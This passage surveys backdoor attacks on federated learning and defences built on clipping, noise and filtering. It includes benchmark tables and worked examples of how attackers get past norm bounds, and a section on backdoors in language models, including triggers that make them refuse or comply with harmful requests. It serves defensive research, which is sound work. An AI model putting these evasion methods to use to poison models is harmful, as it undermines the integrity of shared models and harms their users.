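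Later papers have not settled the question. Naseri and colleagues write "variance σ=0.025", which combines the two versions, and say the noise is added to each update. *Attack of the Tails* describes the noise by its standard deviation and adds it to the combined model. Where the noise is added affects its strength, because averaging 30 updates with independent noise divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5.

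Sun and colleagues do not explain how to choose the bound or the noise. They say only that some reasonable values from the privacy literature worked well, and they leave algorithms for learning both values as an open question. Researchers who wanted to test the defence had to devise their own methods. For example, *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) describes a rule for the bound, and *FLAME* (2021) gives a formula that relates the noise to the bound.

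### Certified predictions

Experiments show only that a defence stopped the attacks someone tried. In *CRFL* (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning), Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that, with clipping and noise, no backdoor below a certain size can change a given prediction.

CRFL clips the shared model rather than individual updates. After averaging the updates in each round, the server scales down the model's parameters if their combined norm exceeds a bound $\rho$. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends out the result. After the last round, it clips the model without adding noise.

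To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in most of the experiments) and runs the input through each one. It returns the class predicted most often, or abstains if that class's lead is too small to be statistically reliable.

A scaled attack can still replace the model with a backdoored one whose norm is within $\rho$, even when the whole model is clipped. The protection comes from the noise and the honest training that follows.

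The guarantee applies to one input at a time. The server's answer for that input is the same as it would have been without the attack, as long as the size of the backdoor is below a limit called the certified radius. The size is the norm of the change the attacker makes to each poisoned training example. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, and adding a white two-by-two patch to a black background is a change of size 2.

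The proof compares the attacked training run with a hypothetical run in which the attacker behaved honestly. Because of the noise, each run produces a distribution of possible models. In the round of the attack, the centres of the two distributions move apart, and they move further the stronger the attack is. More noise widens both distributions, so they overlap more.

In later rounds every client trains honestly, and applying the same training procedure to both clouds cannot make them easier to tell apart. If the clouds still overlap enough at the end and the winner of the vote has a clear lead, the attack cannot have changed the winner.

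For $k$ identical attackers among $n$ equally weighted clients, with the same noise in every round, the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,A}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\big)}{C}}, \qquad A = \frac{k\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,q}{n}$$

$p_1$ is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and $p_2$ is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's. $L$ measures how strongly a change in a training example can change the gradient. $A$ is the strength of the attack, which depends on the scaling factor $\gamma$, the number of local training steps $\tau$, the local learning rate $\eta$ and the poisoned share $q$ of each training batch. $C$, which is at most 1, accounts for the honest rounds after the attack.

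In their experiments on MNIST, another dataset of handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues made one of 20 clients malicious and used $\gamma = 10$, $\tau = 30$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $q = 0.05$, so $A$ is 0.00075. The noise $\sigma$ was 0.01, $L$ was about 4.1 and $C$ was practically 1. With these settings, if the winning class has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the certified radius is about 1.3, which covers a single white pixel but not the two-by-two patch. Xie and colleagues' test backdoor had a size of 0.1.

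Lowering the clipping bound $\rho$ increases the radius by reducing $L$, which Xie and colleagues calculate as $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$ for their model. Halving $\rho$ from 3 to 1.5 would increase the radius by about half. But a model with a small norm may not be able to learn its task, so they raised the bound during training. On MNIST, it started at about 2 and rose by 0.1 per round.

A lower $\rho$ can also reduce $C$, which includes a factor of $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma) - 1$ for each later round, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\rho = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, this factor is indistinguishable from 1, so further honest rounds do not enlarge the radius. Lowering the factor to 0.95 would require noise on each parameter of about half the norm of the entire model, which would probably drown out what the model had learned.

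### What the guarantee costs and assumes

Stronger noise during training extended certified robustness to larger backdoors but reduced accuracy on all three datasets that Xie and colleagues tested. Noise in the final vote had little effect on accuracy. They report these results as curves, without a single figure for the accuracy loss. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that noise that stopped a stronger attack, F3BA, in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half compared with plain averaging.

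The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. That is true of logistic regression, the simple one-layer model that Xie and colleagues used in all their experiments, but not of the neural network in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues say that calculating $L$ efficiently for general neural networks is still an open problem.

Their formula for $L$ also covers only changes to the image, not to its label, although a backdoor usually changes both. Sun and colleagues' attacker changed only the labels, so radii calculated from it would not apply to that attack.

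The theorem also assumes that the malicious clients each attack only once, all in the same round, and train honestly from then on. Xie and colleagues suggest applying the analysis again for each new attack, but they certify only the single-round case in their experiments. An attacker who appears in every round, as in Sun and colleagues' main test, leaves no honest rounds between attacks.

To calculate a radius, the server needs the number of attackers, their scaling factor, their local training settings and the share of poisoned data, or at least an upper limit on their combined strength $A$. It normally knows few of these. In the MNIST example, a server that assumes a scaling factor of 10 would certify a radius of 1.3, but if the attacker scales by 100, the formula gives only 0.13.

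## The same defence against different attacks

A server has to set its clipping bound before it knows which attack it will face. Sun and colleagues chose their bound by testing it against one kind of attack. Dao and colleagues tested a clipping server against six attacks in BackFed, their benchmark for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. Clipping eliminated one of the attacks but had little effect on several others.

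### How the benchmark works

The main task uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dao and colleagues split its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and the server picks 10 clients per round. The other image task, FEMNIST, uses handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. Each of its 3,550 writers is a client, and the server picks 30 per round. The attacker controls 10% of clients, so an average round includes one malicious client on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST.

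On CIFAR-10, honest clients first trained the model for 2,000 rounds, until it classified 74% of test images correctly. The server then switched on clipping, and training continued for another 300 rounds without an attack to give the model time to adjust. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and honest clients then trained for 300 more to show how long the backdoor survived.

In the scaled attack, the malicious clients take part in a single round and multiply their updates, as in model replacement. In the other five attacks, whenever the server picks malicious clients, they poison 20 of every 64 training examples and send their updates unscaled. One uses a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger, another splits the patch among the malicious clients, and another uses rare inputs with no patch. The last two, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger so that the current model already tends to give the target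 answer. A3FL computes a patch, and IBA trains a small network to alter the image.

The table gives backdoor success rates. For the repeated attacks, they are averages over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
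| Split trigger | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Testing clipping against only one attack can be misleading, because it stopped the scaled attack almost completely but had no apparent effect on IBA. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered the fixed trigger's success rate by 9 points and A3FL's by 7. On FEMNIST, it reduced the success of none of the repeated attacks, and four of them did slightly better with clipping. Dao and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so those small increases may be due to chance.

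Clipping did help against the split trigger on CIFAR-10, but that attack was already weak. The attack works best when all the malicious clients take part in the same round, and random sampling seldom selects them all at once.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Dao and colleagues do not state the clipping bound in the paper or its appendix, and refer readers to the configuration files of their code. The results show each attack at a single bound and do not include the norms of honest clients' updates, which would show how tight that bound was. A lower bound might have stopped the fixed trigger.

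With no attack, a model trained from scratch reached a clean accuracy of 73.3% with clipping and 74.8% with plain averaging, so the bound was at least loose enough to preserve most of the accuracy. These figures appear under a heading about FEMNIST, but they may be for CIFAR-10, because the table does not name its dataset and 74.8% is close to the accuracy of the pretrained CIFAR-10 model. In the same table, taking the median of the updates gave 54.1%, and Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the update for parameters on which too few clients agree, gave 27.9%. Robust Learning Rate held four of the five repeated attacks on FEMNIST to a success rate of 0.3% or less, but a model with such low clean accuracy is of little use.

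*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* reports that the honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local passes strongly influence backdoor success, whatever settings the malicious clients use. Researchers often choose these values ad hoc, which tends to make attacks look stronger and defences weaker. A success rate of 48.9% under clipping therefore depends on the training setup as well as on the bound and the attack.

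### Why a small update can carry a backdoor

A scaled attack has to implant the backdoor in one round, so its updates are much longer than honest ones. An attacker who can return in later rounds can instead train for the same number of steps as an honest client, at the same learning rate and mostly on correct examples, which produces an update of ordinary length. Dao and colleagues say the median and similar rules fail against repeated attacks because the share of poisoned data is low.

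Suppose a toy model has two parameters, one for the ordinary task and one for the backdoor. In a round of ten clients, nine honest clients send the update (3, 0) and the attacker sends (2.8, 1). The attacker's update has a norm of 2.97, slightly below the honest norm of 3, so a server that checks only the norm would not flag it. Averaging the ten updates moves the model 0.1 towards the backdoor.

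A bound of 3 leaves all ten updates unchanged. A bound of 1.5 halves the honest updates and shortens the attacker's to about (1.41, 0.50), so the model moves 0.05 towards the backdoor each round. If the backdoor starts to work once the model has moved 2 towards it, and honest training doesn't undo any of that movement, the attacker needs 20 rounds under the looser bound and 40 under the tighter one, both a small part of a 300-round attack.

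A scaled attack on the same model gets only one round, and even the looser bound lets it move the model by at most 0.3, far short of 2.

Tightening the bound can also make a backdoor last longer. With plain averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate slowed the fixed-trigger attack but helped the backdoor survive after the attacker left, because the honest updates that would overwrite it also counted for less. A bound low enough to shorten every update acts like a lower learning rate, so it should have the same drawback. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, however, the fixed trigger stayed above 50% success for 127 rounds after the attack when clipping was used and 263 when it was not, possibly because the backdoor was weaker to begin with under clipping.

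### Triggers that need almost no change to the model

An optimised trigger reduces how far the model's weights must move to implant the backdoor. The model does not initially associate a fixed white patch with the target class, so the attacker must train it to do so. Optimised patterns resemble features that the model already associates with that class.

Suppose optimisation reduces the distance from 2 to 0.2. The server would have to cut its bound to a tenth to delay the attacker as long as before. If the bound was already below the norms of honest updates, that cut would also make honest learning ten times slower.

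In the extreme case, the distance is zero. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers could succeed on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update. No clipping bound can prevent this, because the honestly trained model already has the weakness. An input that exploits such a weakness is called an adversarial example.

*Attack of the Tails* proves that, in the general case, a model robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples. Robustness to adversarial examples is itself a major open problem. The paper also argues that gradient-based or polynomial-time methods are unlikely to be able to detect a backdoor in a federated model. These results concern defences in general, and they do not rule out a bound that stops a particular backdoor.

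Optimised triggers have practical weaknesses too. The malicious clients must share the current trigger with one another, and in IBA they train the trigger network until it reaches a set success rate, which can take too long. In a version of the benchmark for a 2026 conference, Dao and colleagues report that most of the attacks need so much computation that a server could hinder them by enforcing a deadline. They also found errors in published code that made several attacks look stronger than they were. A3FL's code, for instance, allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this weakened the attack considerably.

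### Backdoors on rare inputs

In Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, honest clients' examples could counter the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* proposed attacks that avoid this by using inputs that look easy to classify but lie in the tail of the distribution, meaning they almost never occur in the training or test data.

If hardly any honest client has such an input, honest updates contain almost no information about how to classify it. The attacker can change the model's answer on that input while matching honest clients on ordinary ones. The malicious update can then resemble an honest one in both direction and size, and the server measures no loss of clean accuracy. The paper reports that this approach worked in image classification, handwriting recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis, though the attacker has to tune it carefully.

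The FEMNIST results fit the argument well. With clipping, the rare-input backdoor reached 93.8% and stayed above 50% for 184 rounds after the attack, compared with 51 rounds for the fixed patch. Dao and colleagues suggest that a model merely memorises a fixed patch and forgets it as it trains on normal examples, whereas unusual inputs have broader features that normal training disturbs less.

On CIFAR-10, rare inputs were no more effective than the fixed patch. They succeeded about 47% of the time with or without clipping, so using rare inputs does not guarantee a strong backdoor.

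### Defences that look at more than size

FLAME discards updates whose direction looks unusual, clips the rest and adds noise. Despite the added filtering and noise, it did worse than plain averaging against four of the five repeated attacks in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests. The fifth, IBA, succeeded every time under both.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | Clipping | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
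| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 48.9% | 84.2% |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 9.5% | 49.6% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 46.8% | 58.0% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 99.6% |

FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the fixed-trigger attack, and 96% of the updates it discarded were honest. In rounds without an attacker, it still discarded 39.3% of updates. These errors probably explain why FLAME helped the attacker. If the server drops four honest updates from a round of ten and keeps the malicious one, the attacker's weight in the average rises from one tenth to one sixth.

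On FEMNIST, FLAME caught 69.4% of the malicious updates in the fixed-trigger attack but only 7% in the rare-input attack. Dao and colleagues caution that FLAME is sensitive to its settings and that their own implementation may contain errors, so a well-tuned version may catch more.

Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, had almost the opposite strengths to clipping on CIFAR-10. It held the success rate of the repeated fixed trigger to 5.1%, but the scaled attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time. Dao and colleagues explain that the scaled malicious updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum tended to choose one of them.

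### Combining defences in Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues propose a theory of why defences have such different strengths. They describe an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Clipping, Krum and other rules that limit or reject outliers, which they call the anvil, work best when $\delta$ is large. If $\delta$ is small enough, the malicious updates pass through these defences.

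The hammer is a defence that removes a backdoor already in the model by training the model further on a small set of clean data. It works best when $\delta$ is small, because a little retraining is then enough. Removing a deeply embedded backdoor would take so much retraining that the model would lose much of what it had learned from the clients.

Suppose the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$ and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both can succeed only if

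$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$$

and if $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, no such deviation exists. Fenaux and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, supported by experiments, that some pairs of defences close the gap completely.

Against clipping, Fenaux and colleagues' all-knowing attacker rescales each update to a norm of exactly the clipping bound, $M$. A loose bound therefore helps this attacker, because it can lengthen a short malicious update to reach the bound. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, a single malicious client reached 90.5% backdoor success against clipping, while clean accuracy was 87.9%. Fenaux and colleagues report that one such client was enough at any bound that still let the model learn properly. A much smaller bound would have stopped the attack but greatly reduced accuracy. They do not list the bounds they tried or the accuracy at each.

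For the hammer, they adapted a method that retrains a model with a learning rate that rises and falls on a schedule. The high rates made training unstable, so they limited the norm of each gradient during retraining. This second use of clipping is unrelated to malicious clients. The best limit depended mainly on how many clean examples the server had.

The next table shows how many of the 20 clients the attacker needed to break each defence, without and with retraining. The last two columns describe the combined defence at the number of attackers that broke it, or at eight if none did. Multi-Metrics scores each update by three measures of its distance from the others and averages the 30% that score best.

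| Defence | Attackers needed without retraining | Attackers needed with retraining | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Retraining improved clipping without making it secure. The three other combinations withstood eight attackers, and did so again with heterogeneous client data and on the MNIST digits. Two attackers broke another outlier rule, which takes the median of group averages, with or without retraining. The theory explains how a combination can fail but does not predict which ones will, because $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are unknown until someone runs attacks.

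Fenaux and colleagues count an attack as defeated if it succeeds less than 50% of the time, so a defence can count as successful even when the backdoor works on more than a third of triggered images. They describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but the three surviving combinations lowered it by between 5 and 10 points from the 84.6% the model reached with eight attackers and no defence.

### Is an all-knowing attacker a fair test?

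Real attackers can rarely see honest clients' updates before sending their own. Results that assume they can may therefore be too pessimistic for Krum, where the attacker uses those updates to search for the most harmful update that the rule will still select. The assumption matters little for clipping, because an attacker needs only the bound to rescale an update, and some servers send the bound to every client.

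The share of malicious clients matters more. To control 5% of clients, an attacker would need to compromise only one hospital in a group of 20, but 500,000 phones in a system of ten million. The result is therefore a serious warning mainly for small federations.

A worst-case attacker is a good test of a claim that a defence is secure. Clipping fails this test, but it stopped the scaled attack in Dao and colleagues' benchmark with a small loss of accuracy, so it still offers real protection where the attackers are expected to be careless.

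Passing the test also does not show that a defence stops every weaker attacker, because an attacker with less information may use a better trigger. Fenaux and colleagues tested their combinations against several published attacks and stopped them all, but they did not test A3FL or IBA. A trigger that works on an honestly trained model needs no malicious update, so $\delta$ is zero. Retraining on clean data moves the model towards an honestly trained one, which may have the same weakness.

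The server in these experiments also has a set of 2,000 clean images, an advantage that many real servers lack. Fenaux and colleagues found that more data helped little, and that the server could decide when to stop retraining by monitoring clean accuracy alone.

### Language models

Results on images may not carry over to text. Dao and colleagues attacked a small next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments and a compact language model, ALBERT, trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. Without clipping, repeated model-replacement attacks reached more than 95% success on both models, and success stayed above that level for the 200 rounds after the attackers left. ALBERT's clean accuracy dropped by more than 3% when the attack began and then recovered, so later accuracy checks alone would not have revealed the attack.

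The evidence on clipping in large language models is indirect. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten clients jointly fine-tune three models with about seven billion parameters each: LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. To save computation, the clients trained only small added matrices, which in LLaMA2 contain about 17 million parameters. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in each of the 20 rounds. The comparison included two existing defences, FLAME, which includes clipping, and FreqFed, which provides no evidence about clipping.

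Chen and colleagues used five attacks to plant a backdoor in LLaMA2 that made the model respond with negative sentiment when the trigger appeared. The attacks succeeded 44% to 92% of the time with plain averaging and 49% to 88% of the time with FLAME, and four of the five succeeded more often with FLAME. FLAME did better in other tests. When the trigger made Mistral refuse requests, for example, FLAME cut one attack's success rate from 39% to 5%, though it raised another's from 21% to 44%.

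Some of the other figures are weak evidence about backdoors. In the tests where the trigger was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, LLaMA2 with plain averaging complied with 43% to 57% of them when the trigger was present. It also complied with 40% to 47% without the trigger, so most of the measured success did not depend on the trigger.

The malicious clients multiplied their updates by only 1.2. If an update had an honest client's norm before this scaling, clipping it back to that norm removes a sixth of its length and leaves its direction unchanged. With four attackers among ten clients, the malicious updates would still make up 40% of the average.

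Chen and colleagues argue that an update's direction is much more informative than its size in this setting, because the norms of honest updates vary with the amount of data, the learning rate and the stage of training. They noticed that malicious updates resembled one another more closely than honest ones did, since the attackers shared a goal and the honest clients had different data. Their defence compares the directions of all updates and gives no weight to clients whose pattern of similarities stands out. It kept the success rate of most negative-sentiment and refusal attacks below 10%. An attacker who knew of the defence could try to make the malicious updates less alike.

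## Bounds computed from each round's updates

A server that can see each client's update can measure the norms in every round and compute a clipping bound from them. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues built a defence of the same name around this idea and compared it with fixed bounds, using network traffic from household devices such as cameras and power plugs. The model learns to recognise normal traffic so that it can flag infected devices, and the backdoor makes it accept traffic from the Mirai malware as normal.

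With a fixed bound of 0.5, the backdoor never worked, but clean accuracy fell to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the backdoor always worked if the attacker poisoned at least 35% of a malicious client's training data. FLAME's computed bound kept backdoor success at 0% and clean accuracy high.

Both fixed bounds failed, but they differ by a factor of 20, so a fixed bound between them might still work. A more general objection to fixed bounds is that the norms of honest clients' updates change during training.

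### Honest norms shrink

Nguyen and colleagues found that the average norm of honest updates fell in later rounds on three datasets. Once a model fits the clients' data fairly well, training changes it less, so the updates get smaller. *Meta Federated Learning* reports the same decline, as does *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

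Suppose honest updates have a norm of about 4 early in training and 1 near the end. A fixed bound of 4 doesn't slow early learning, but it later lets a malicious client send an update four times as long as an honest one. A fixed bound of 1 prevents this but shortens every honest update early in training to a quarter of its length. Allowing oversized updates in later rounds is especially risky because Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted late in training last longest.

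The norms of honest updates don't always decline smoothly. *FTA* (2023), which describes a backdoor attack with flexible triggers, reports that they fluctuate when training starts from scratch, which makes a fixed bound hard to set. A fixed bound can still be enough when norms decline, as a bound of 3 was throughout Sun and colleagues' digit experiment.

### How FLAME sets its bound

In each round, the server first compares the directions of the updates. For each pair of clients it computes the cosine distance

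$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

which is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Scaling an update leaves this distance unchanged. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for a group of similar updates that includes more than half of the clients, and the server rejects every update outside that group.

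This filter makes many mistakes. In a word-prediction test on Reddit comments, only 22.2% of the updates it rejected were malicious, but all the updates it accepted were honest. On CIFAR-10, 23.8% of the rejected updates and 13.8% of the accepted ones were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove only the most harmful updates, and they rely on clipping and noise to deal with the rest.

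The server next sets the clipping bound to the median norm of all $n$ updates, including the rejected ones:

$$M_t = \text{median}\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert, \dots, \lVert\Delta_n\rVert\big)$$

If more than half of the clients are honest, this median lies between the smallest and largest honest norms. If it excluded the rejected updates, it could fall outside this range when the filter rejected too many honest clients.

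Finally, the server clips the $L$ accepted updates to $M_t$, averages them with equal weights and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{clip}(\Delta_l) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sigma_t = \lambda M_t$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images and word prediction and to 0.01 for network traffic. Since the noise is proportional to the bound, it shrinks as the updates do, whereas constant noise could obscure the small updates late in training.

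### The median applied to ten updates

Suppose seven honest clients send updates with norms of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and three attackers send updates with norms of 8, 9 and 10. The fifth and sixth of the ten norms are 1.4 and 1.5, so the median is 1.45. Clipping to this bound shortens two honest updates slightly and reduces each malicious one to 1.45. If the attackers' updates point in the same direction and the filter accepts all ten updates, the attackers can move the model by 0.435, compared with 2.7 under plain averaging.

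The next table compares bounds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the median. The third column gives the sum of the honest updates' norms after clipping, as a percentage of the sum before clipping. The last column gives the attackers' share of the sum of all ten norms.

| Rule | Bound | Honest length kept | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | None | 100% | 75% |
| 1.5 × median | 2.175 | 100% | 42% |
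| Median | 1.45 | 98% | 33% |
| Half the median | 0.725 | 56% | 30% |

In this example, lowering the bound from 1.5 times the median to the median removes little of the honest clients' learning and substantially reduces the attackers' share. Lowering it again, to half the median, removes almost half of the honest clients' learning and reduces the attackers' share by only three percentage points. At that bound the server clips every client's update, and the attackers' share can't fall below three tenths.

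Nguyen and colleagues tested the same three choices on the traffic data and concluded that the median gave the best balance of accuracy and security. They plot the comparison but don't give numbers for how much clean accuracy fell at half the median or how often the backdoor succeeded at 1.5 times the median. The result is also specific to their data. When the norms of honest updates vary more than in the example, clipping to the median shortens some of those updates much more.

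The example also shows why the server includes the rejected updates in the median. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts the three attackers' updates and only the three honest updates with the smallest norms. The median of those six norms is 4.6, nearly three times the largest honest norm, whereas the median of all ten is still 1.45.

The three attackers can shift the bound, but only within the honest range, so Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstate when they say that the adversary cannot influence it. The honest clients alone would produce a median of 1.3. The attackers raise it to 1.45 by sending long updates, and they could lower it to 1.15 by sending updates of almost zero length.

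### What each part of FLAME contributes

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME against an attack that keeps malicious updates close to honest ones during training and then scales them up. FLAME reduced backdoor success from 81.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 0% on word prediction and network traffic. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. Against a backdoor on rare CIFAR-10 images, FLAME cut success from 42.8% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell by 5 points, to 79.3%. These results are much better than those in Dao and colleagues' later benchmark, where FLAME made several attacks more successful.

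To separate the effects of the three parts, Nguyen and colleagues ran the traffic task with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, and added fixed amounts of noise. Each cell gives backdoor success followed by clean accuracy.

| Standard deviation of noise | Noise only | Filtering and noise | Filtering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
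| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor only by ruining the model. With filtering, the smallest amount of noise was enough, and adding clipping restored clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that filtering and clipping each reduce the noise needed to remove the backdoor. The table supports this for filtering but can't show it for clipping, because filtering had already brought backdoor success to zero at the lowest noise level.

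Another test on CIFAR-10 combined a simpler clustering method with a fixed bound of 1.0 and fixed noise. Backdoor success was 51.9% and clean accuracy 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for FLAME. This is weak evidence against fixed bounds because the clustering method also differed.

### What the noise theorem proves

FLAME's noise formula comes from differential privacy. Nguyen and colleagues set

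$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

and state a theorem that noise of size $\lambda M_t$ makes the model free of backdoors. They take the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy to be a clean one and a poisoned one. If training is about equally likely to produce any given model from either dataset, the poison can't have had much effect.

The amount of noise required depends on sensitivity, the largest change that the poisoned data can make to the result. The server can't measure this without the clients' data, so Nguyen and colleagues use the clipping bound as an approximation. They justify this for linear models, whose output is

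$$w \cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the parameters $w$ and the input $x$. A backdoor that greatly changes the length or direction of $w$ can greatly change the output, so it has high sensitivity. Filtering removes large changes of direction and clipping removes large changes of length, which should leave less for the noise to hide.

The proof doesn't extend to deep neural networks. Nguyen and colleagues say that proving the result for these networks is an open problem even when one machine holds all the data, so they rely on experiments. All the models in their main tests are neural networks, so the theorem doesn't certify any of those results.

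Their privacy settings also make the theoretical limit very weak. The values of $\varepsilon$ are 395 for network traffic, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. All three exceed the earlier example's total of 300, which was already too large to give a meaningful limit. The definition of differential privacy also compares datasets that differ in one record, while an attacker usually poisons many.

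The traffic model has about 507,000 parameters, and adding noise of $0.01M_t$ to each produces a noise vector about seven times as long as the clipping bound. Most of that noise is unrelated to the backdoor. Along the backdoor's direction, it typically moves the model by only $0.01M_t$, whereas three attackers in a round of ten can move it by $0.3M_t$. This calculation gives little reason to expect the noise to cancel a coordinated attack in one round, so the case for FLAME's noise depends on the test results.

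### If attackers are the majority

The median is a safe bound only while attackers send fewer than half of the updates. Suppose four more attackers join the example, so that there are seven attackers and seven honest clients, and the smallest malicious norm is still 8. The median becomes the average of 1.6 and 8, which is 4.8. With an eighth attacker it becomes 8, and the attackers can raise it as high as they like by sending updates with larger norms.

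Filtering has the same weakness. FLAME treats the largest group of similar updates as honest, so attackers who form a majority and send similar updates can cause the server to reject the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME worked only below 50%. At exactly 50%, it accepted every update.

### If attackers match honest norms

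Attackers can also avoid clipping by sending updates of ordinary norm. If all three attackers in the example send updates with a norm of 1.3, the median is 1.3. Clipping then shortens three honest updates and leaves the malicious ones unchanged. The attackers can move the model by 0.39 in one round, only about a tenth less than when they sent norms of 8, 9 and 10.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a similar strategy on the traffic data. They made 80 of 200 clients malicious and had each one poison a random 5% to 20% of its data, which made malicious and honest updates harder to tell apart. With filtering alone, the backdoor succeeded every time. With all of FLAME's parts in use, about two thirds of the accepted updates were still malicious, yet backdoor success was 0% and clean accuracy was 100%. They explain that a malicious update close to the honest ones has less effect, which the noise can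 remove.

In *FTA*'s tests, the server dropped the largest and smallest updates in each round and set the bound to the average norm of the rest. This bound weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet). It had less effect on the paper's own new attack, which needed much smaller updates to plant its backdoor. The new attack also got past FLAME.

The conflicting results are consistent with the earlier point that backdoors differ in how much they have to change the model. A computed bound stops only backdoors that need updates with larger norms than honest clients' updates.

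The bound from FTA's averaging rule also depends on how many updates the server drops. In the example with malicious norms of 8, 9 and 10, dropping one update from each end gives a bound of 3.14, about twice the largest honest norm. Dropping three from each end gives 1.45, the same as the median.

### If nobody attacks

The median rule clips about half of the updates even when every client is honest. Without the attackers, the seven clients in the example have a median norm of 1.3, so the server shortens three of their updates and removes 7% of the total length. *Fedward* (2023) argues that when there are few attackers, FLAME's bound removes most of the important information from honest clients. That overstates the loss in this example because the norms are similar, but if the largest honest norm were 6 instead of 1.6, the bound would still be 1.3 and that client would keep only 22% of its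 update's length.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much FLAME slows training for six types of household device, with no attackers present. FLAME needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and at most 4, to reach 99% of the accuracy of undefended training. This small delay includes the effects of filtering and noise as well as clipping. The measurements don't show how FLAME affects clients whose data differ from everyone else's.

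The earlier example with ten targets shows how such a client can lose its influence on where the model settles. Nine clients pull a one-parameter model towards 1 and the tenth pulls it towards −9. The model settled at 0.89 with a fixed bound of 1, but it settles at 1 when the bound is the median. As the model approaches the nine clients' target, their updates shrink, and so does the bound. After clipping, the tenth client pulls only as hard as one of the other nine, so it can slow the model but can't stop it from reaching 1. FLAME's filter would probably reject the tenth client anyway, because its update points the opposite way.

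Nguyen and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data differed. They divided the clients into ten groups, one for each CIFAR-10 class. When the share of a client's images that came from its group's class rose from 60% to 100%, clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. But every client belonged to a group with similar data, so none was in the tenth client's position.

### Other bounds that follow the norms

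In *Resisting Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021) also adjusted the clipping bound during training. They studied attacks by several colluding clients and concluded that fixed clipping fails mainly because the bound stays the same while honest updates change as the model converges.

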